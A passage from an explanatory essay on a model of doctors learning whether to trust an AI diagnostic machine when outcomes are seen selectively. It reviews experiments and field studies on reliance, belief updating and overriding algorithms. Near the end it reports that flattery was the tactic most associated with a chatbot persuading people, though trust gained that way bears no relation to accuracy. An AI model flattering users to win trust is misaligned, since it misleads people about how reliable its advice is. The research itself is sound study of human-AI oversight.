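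But heavy weights make her belief volatile. At a share of 5%, each check counts twenty times, so a single missed cancer subtracts 22 from her log odds, enough to turn near-certainty that the machine is better into near-certainty that it is worse. Her belief would be steadier if she picked a random sample of all cases, including those with alarms, and learned only from that sample, counting every case once. She would need about 40 such cases on average to become 99% sure of the better machine. The harder problem is ethical. Nearly every extra biopsy would be needless, since 81 of the 82 patients whom the better machine clears are healthy. A later check-up or a search of cancer registries could reveal many of the same outcomes without harming anyone.

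The abstract also mentions guidelines on when to fully adopt or reject a machine but doesn't state them. The theorems on the unprejudiced supervisor support some advice. Where the base rate is below pᴮ, she can hesitate forever only if the machine is better, so long hesitation is a reason to adopt it. At a base rate of 10%, a worse machine would lower her log odds by at least 4 per 100 patients on average, so a doctor who is still hesitating after a thousand patients almost certainly has the better machine. Lasting distrust is a good reason to reject the machine at any base rate. A surgeon in the referral clinic who has long trusted her machine could set her old record aside, start from an even belief and follow her own judgment again. If the machine is the worse type, she would need about 50 patients on average to become 99% sure of it.

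## What experiments and field records show

De Véricourt and Gurkan prove theorems and report no data on people. The supervisor in their model learns from the outcomes she sees and ignores the cases whose outcomes she doesn't see. Experimenters can look for both habits in real supervisors, and the evidence is fairly good for the first and mixed for the second. No published experiment seems to test the whole model, with a machine of unknown quality, outcomes that appear only after the supervisor acts, and different base rates.

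### When people see every outcome

Most studies of AI advice give people little chance to learn from outcomes. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) re-analyzed 74 studies that compared people assisted by AI with people alone and AI alone. Only 10 showed participants the correct answers. In those studies, assisted people did better than either people or AI alone, whichever was stronger, by 0.12 standard deviations, while in the rest they did worse by 0.17. Neither figure is clearly different from zero, and the 95% interval for the difference between them runs from −0.01 to 0.69. The gap was wider where the AI also explained its advice. Assisted people then did better by 0.30 if they saw the correct answers and worse by 0.31 if they didn't.

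None of the 74 studies varied only the feedback, so something else about the studies may explain the difference. The typical study also lasted only 30 cases, while in the running example even an ideal learner who sees every outcome needs about 40 to become 99% sure of the better machine.

Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, tested how feedback affects reliance on a chatbot. Participants answered 30 two-choice questions about science, logic and probability, then discussed five of them with the chatbot. In the first four conversations, it argued for the correct answer every time, half the time or never. The researchers used the fifth to measure how much participants had come to rely on it. When participants had learned the correct answer after each conversation, the chatbot that was always right persuaded them 67% of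 the time and the one that was always wrong 21%. Without feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, so participants couldn't tell good advice from bad. They tended to rely on the chatbot heavily at first and to lose trust only when they saw it fail.

Unlike the supervisor in the model, people may not revise their beliefs after every outcome. *The Belief Update Gate* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) analyzes 7,200 decisions by 240 people. After each decision, they learned whether the AI was right and then reported how accurate they expected it to be. In 67.3% of cases, their estimate did not change. When it did, it moved on average by almost as much as Bayes' rule implies.

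A supervisor's belief may change slightly without changing what she reports, as Biswas and colleagues point out. In the running example, an undecided supervisor expects the machine to be right 80% of the time. One correct recommendation raises that to 81%, and one error lowers it to 75%. If she reports in round numbers, she will appear to ignore successes and notice only failures, even though she is following Bayes' rule exactly.

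### When outcomes depend on the decision

The closest evidence on the second habit comes from experiments without AI. In *Endogenous sample selection*, Esponda and Vespa (2018) asked people to recommend a risky project or a safe one in each of 100 rounds. Two computer players also made recommendations, and the majority decided. Participants saw how the risky project turned out only if the group chose it. The computers' recommendations could depend on whether the project was good, so the risky projects that went ahead could be better than average. Participants who understood this had enough data to correct for it, but almost no one did so optimally.

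This supports de Véricourt and Gurkan's assumption that the supervisor learns nothing from her unverified cases.

*Constructivist Coding*, published in *Psychological Science* in 2007, reports a less discouraging result. People who received selective feedback performed no worse afterwards than people who received complete feedback. They reconstructed their experience from what they knew about the task in general, rather than simply storing the outcomes they saw. *Why don't they learn?*, a commentary on hiring, suggests that managers, who often hear nothing about the candidates they reject, probably fill the gap by assuming they were right to reject them.

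A supervisor who counts every case in which she didn't act as one in which not acting was right would not behave like the one in the model. At a base rate of 10%, this mistake helps her. While she obeys the better machine, its 82 negative signals per 100 patients add 20.6 to her log odds that the machine is better. Its alarms subtract only 7.6, so she stops hesitating and learns the truth.

At a base rate of 70%, the same habit of filling in missing outcomes does harm. A surgeon who obeys the worse machine credits it with 42 correct negatives per 100 patients, although half of them are mistakes. A surgeon who distrusts the better machine counts every alarm she ignored as a false alarm, and her log odds that it is the better machine fall by 3.5 per 100 patients. Trust and distrust are both self-confirming, whichever machine she has. So it matters a great deal whether people ignore missing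 outcomes or fill them in, and the experiments don't settle which they do with machine advice.

### How people weigh the machine's advice

The model also assumes that the supervisor combines her own signal with the machine's correctly. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*. They had 180 professional radiologists read chest X-rays with and without AI predictions and with and without the patient's clinical history. The AI was more accurate than almost two-thirds of the radiologists, yet its predictions did not improve their diagnoses on average. The radiologists gave the AI's information too little weight compared with their own and treated the two as independent, although they were correlated.

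That second mistake could be serious in de Véricourt and Gurkan's model, because a supervisor who follows her own signal sees a representative sample of the machine's work only if her errors and the machine's are independent. Suppose instead that the better machine raises a false alarm for 30% of the healthy patients who look ill to the supervising doctor and 5% of the other healthy patients, which is still 10% overall, and that it detects 95% of the cancers she detects and 70% of those she misses, or 90% overall.

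At a base rate of 10%, the supervisor biopsies 260 patients in 1,000 when she follows her own signal. Because her errors and the machine's are correlated, the machine is wrong about 58 of them, compared with 26 if the errors were independent. If she doesn't allow for the correlation, her log odds that the machine is better fall by 1.3 per 100 patients instead of rising by 3.0. They also fall when she obeys the machine, so she permanently rejects it, although she should still side with it in every conflict. The theorem that she never permanently rejects a better machine therefore depends on an assumption that failed in this experiment.

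A later experiment by two of the same economists and a third, reported in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025), points to a different error. Online participants judged whether statements were true, with or without an AI's estimate of the probability. When the AI was confident, participants would have been more accurate if they had followed it. According to the August 2026 version of the paper, participants gave the AI's estimates about the right weight but were overconfident in their own judgment. Errors in combining the two accounted for at least 7.7% of their wrong answers.

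Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026), in *Learning from an Unknown DGP*, studied how people revise a belief when they don't know how reliable the advice is. In 160 rounds, 377 people judged whether a person in a photograph was over 21, saw an AI's recommendation and judged again. They did not learn whether the recommendation was right. They changed their judgments most when the AI contradicted something they had been nearly sure of, and less when they had been unsure.

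Bayes' rule usually implies that a contradiction should move a confident person less than an unsure one. If a source is right 80% of the time, its disagreement should move someone who is 95% sure to 83%, but someone who is 50% sure to 20%. Participants showed the opposite pattern, including those whom the experimenters had told how accurate the AI was. A real supervisor may therefore defer to the machine in conflicts where the model assumes she keeps to her own judgment. This changes what she learns only if it changes which cases she verifies.

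### Professionals who overrule algorithms

Workplace records show that people often make worse decisions when they overrule algorithms. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (2023), Angelova, Dobbie and Yang found that 90% of the judges in one bail system did worse than the algorithm when they overruled it, while the other 10% did better. Hoffman, Kahn and Li's *Discretion in Hiring* (2018) covers 15 firms that introduced a job test. Managers who more often overruled the test's recommendations ended up with worse hires.

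The medical evidence describes radiologists' habits more than their error rates. Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina (2022), whom de Véricourt and Gurkan cite, observed radiologists in three departments of a large American hospital. The AI's results often differed from the radiologists' first judgments and came with no explanation. Only one department consistently used the results in its final decisions, after its radiologists had worked out ways to question them.

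In warehouses and shops, overruling the machine is sometimes reasonable. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2022) found that packers at the Chinese retailer Alibaba departed from the algorithm's instructions for 5.8% of packages. This slowed packing overall, but some packers knew something the algorithm didn't. Van Donselaar and colleagues (2010) found that supermarket managers regularly moved orders from busy days to quiet ones, which may have suited their stores better than the system's plan did. *The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice* (2022) describes a similar pattern in research on operations, where better information can justify overruling but letting people overrule had a negative effect on average.

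Many of these records have the same gaps as the supervisor's. A court learns whether a defendant would commit a crime on bail only if the judge releases him, and a firm learns how long an applicant would have stayed only if it hires him. A packer who takes a larger box doesn't find out whether the items would have fitted into the smaller one. Once a shelf is empty, sales figures no longer show how much customers wanted to buy. The radiology experimenters used the combined opinion of five experienced radiologists as the truth, because most chest conditions have no definitive test and doctors order the tests that do exist selectively.

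Statisticians call this the selective labels problem. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) explains why it is hard to solve when the decision-maker saw something the records omit. A judge may release one defendant and detain another who looks identical on paper because they behaved differently in court. The released defendant's later conduct is then a poor guide to what the detained one would have done. Without further assumptions, the data may only give a range for how the person compares with the algorithm. Angelova and her colleagues could learn more because cases were assigned to judges almost at random, but a single doctor's record has no such assignment.

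### Distrust, overconfidence or biased learning

A record of frequent overruling does not show why it happened. Jason Collins, in *People should use their judgment … except they're often lousy at it*, quotes the researcher Chris Snijders, who usually found that experts with a model's advice did better than experts without it but worse than the model alone. The hesitating doctor fits this pattern, but so would a doctor who disliked machines or one who was overconfident.

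Supervisors overrule a machine more often when their trust in it is low. In Srinivasan and Thomason's *Adjust for Trust* (2026), doctors made a diagnosis, saw an AI's diagnosis, decided again and then learned the truth. They rejected 68% of the AI's correct diagnoses when their trust was low, compared with 40% at other times. They accepted 26% of its wrong ones when their trust was high, compared with 8% when it was lower. The low trust could have come from a prejudice the doctors brought with them or from a one-sided record, and these figures don't show which.

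Asking the supervisor to estimate both her own accuracy and the machine's would separate the explanations better. A distrustful supervisor underrates the machine from the first case. An overconfident one may rate the machine correctly but overrate herself. In the running example, a doctor who believes she is 95% accurate will overrule a machine she knows to be 90% accurate, and no further evidence about the machine will change that. A supervisor whose only problem is biased learning rates herself correctly, but her estimate of the machine falls when she follows it and recovers when she doesn't.

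Another test is to change the base rate while keeping both accuracies and the harm from errors relative to the base rate the same. In the model, a supervisor whose machine decides better than they do keeps overruling it at a base rate of 10% but eventually stops at 50%. Distrust or overconfidence alone does not explain this difference. Biased learning can also make a supervisor trust a worse machine at a high base rate, which neither distrust nor overconfidence explains.

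The explanations can overlap, though. A doctor hears about her needless biopsies but not about most of the cancers she missed, so the same incomplete record that misleads her about the machine may also make her overconfident.

### Machines that change and advice that argues

The theorems describe what a supervisor eventually believes if the machine never changes. A doctor with a 10% base rate who follows her own judgment needs about 150 patients to recognize the better machine. If the supplier replaces the machine after 100 patients, her belief is based on the old one.

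The fact-checking study shows how much replacing the AI model can matter. With GPT-4o, a leading model in mid-2024, the best approach was to leave the uncertain statements to people, who clearly improved the results. Agarwal and colleagues estimated that with GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026, the best combination of people and AI would be only negligibly more accurate than the AI alone.

A supervisor's accuracy can also change. *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers* (2022) reports an experiment in which some participants received advice under a policy that determined when to give it. Their own first predictions improved relative to the algorithm's. De Véricourt and Gurkan's model keeps the supervisor's accuracy fixed, so it cannot represent someone who learns the task from the machine.

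The model's yes-or-no signals are another simplification. The radiologists saw probabilities, and their diagnoses improved when the AI's predictions were confident but got worse when they were uncertain. A single belief about whether the machine is "better" misses this difference. A chatbot fits the model even less well because it can argue. Jones and colleagues found that a conversation persuaded people much more than a bare statement of the answer, and that flattery was the tactic most associated with success, though trust gained that way is unrelated to accuracy. A supervisor also can't compare a chatbot's alarm rate with the expected one if its advice contains no clear alarms.

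The model fits best where a stable system gives many similar yes-or-no recommendations, as in cancer screening or fraud detection.

### What to record and what to check

A supervisor should write down her own judgment, preferably as a probability, before she sees the machine's. Without that entry, nobody can tell later whether the two agreed or how accurate she would have been alone. The record should also include the machine's advice and version, the final decision, the outcome, and why someone checked the outcome.

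A doctor who judges a case before seeing the machine's advice may make less use of that advice, which is a drawback if the machine is better. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy had people watch videos of contestants on a television game show and predict whether they would cooperate. An algorithm flagged some of the videos, and participants relied significantly more on flags they saw before watching than on flags they saw afterwards. A hospital could ask for a prior judgment in only a random share of cases, which would be enough to measure how accurate the doctor and the machine each are.

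Of the cases where nobody acted, the most useful to check are those where the supervisor suspected illness but followed the machine's negative signal. At a base rate of 10%, about 5% of these patients are ill if the machine is the better type and 16% if it is the worse type. When both signals are negative, the figures are 0.3% and 1.2%. Checking a conflict therefore provides, on average, about 13 times as much evidence about the machine's type as checking an agreed negative. It is also easier to justify to the patient because it is more likely to find something. Some random checks of agreed negatives are still necessary, because only they can reveal cancers that both the supervisor and the machine missed.

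The book that Collins quotes recommends that companies "keep score" of how overrides turn out compared with the algorithm's advice. This is sound only if the score includes cases in which nobody acted. Otherwise the company will repeat the supervisor's mistake on a larger scale.

How often a judge overrules an algorithm is a poor substitute for such a score. Raji and Liu (2025), in *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind*, model three influences on how readily a judge follows an algorithm: how often she sees its advice, how many high-risk warnings it gives and how many of its errors she has noticed. In a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, one judge saw risk scores only for even-numbered cases. Such a judge might ignore the scores altogether so as to treat all defendants consistently, but might follow them if she saw them in every case.

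Even without such influences, the override rate is weak evidence of the machine's quality. In the running example, the supervisor overrules the better machine in about 19% of all cases at a base rate of 10%, and in about 1% at a base rate of 32%. The surgeon who has settled on the worse machine is almost certain it is the better one and never overrules it.
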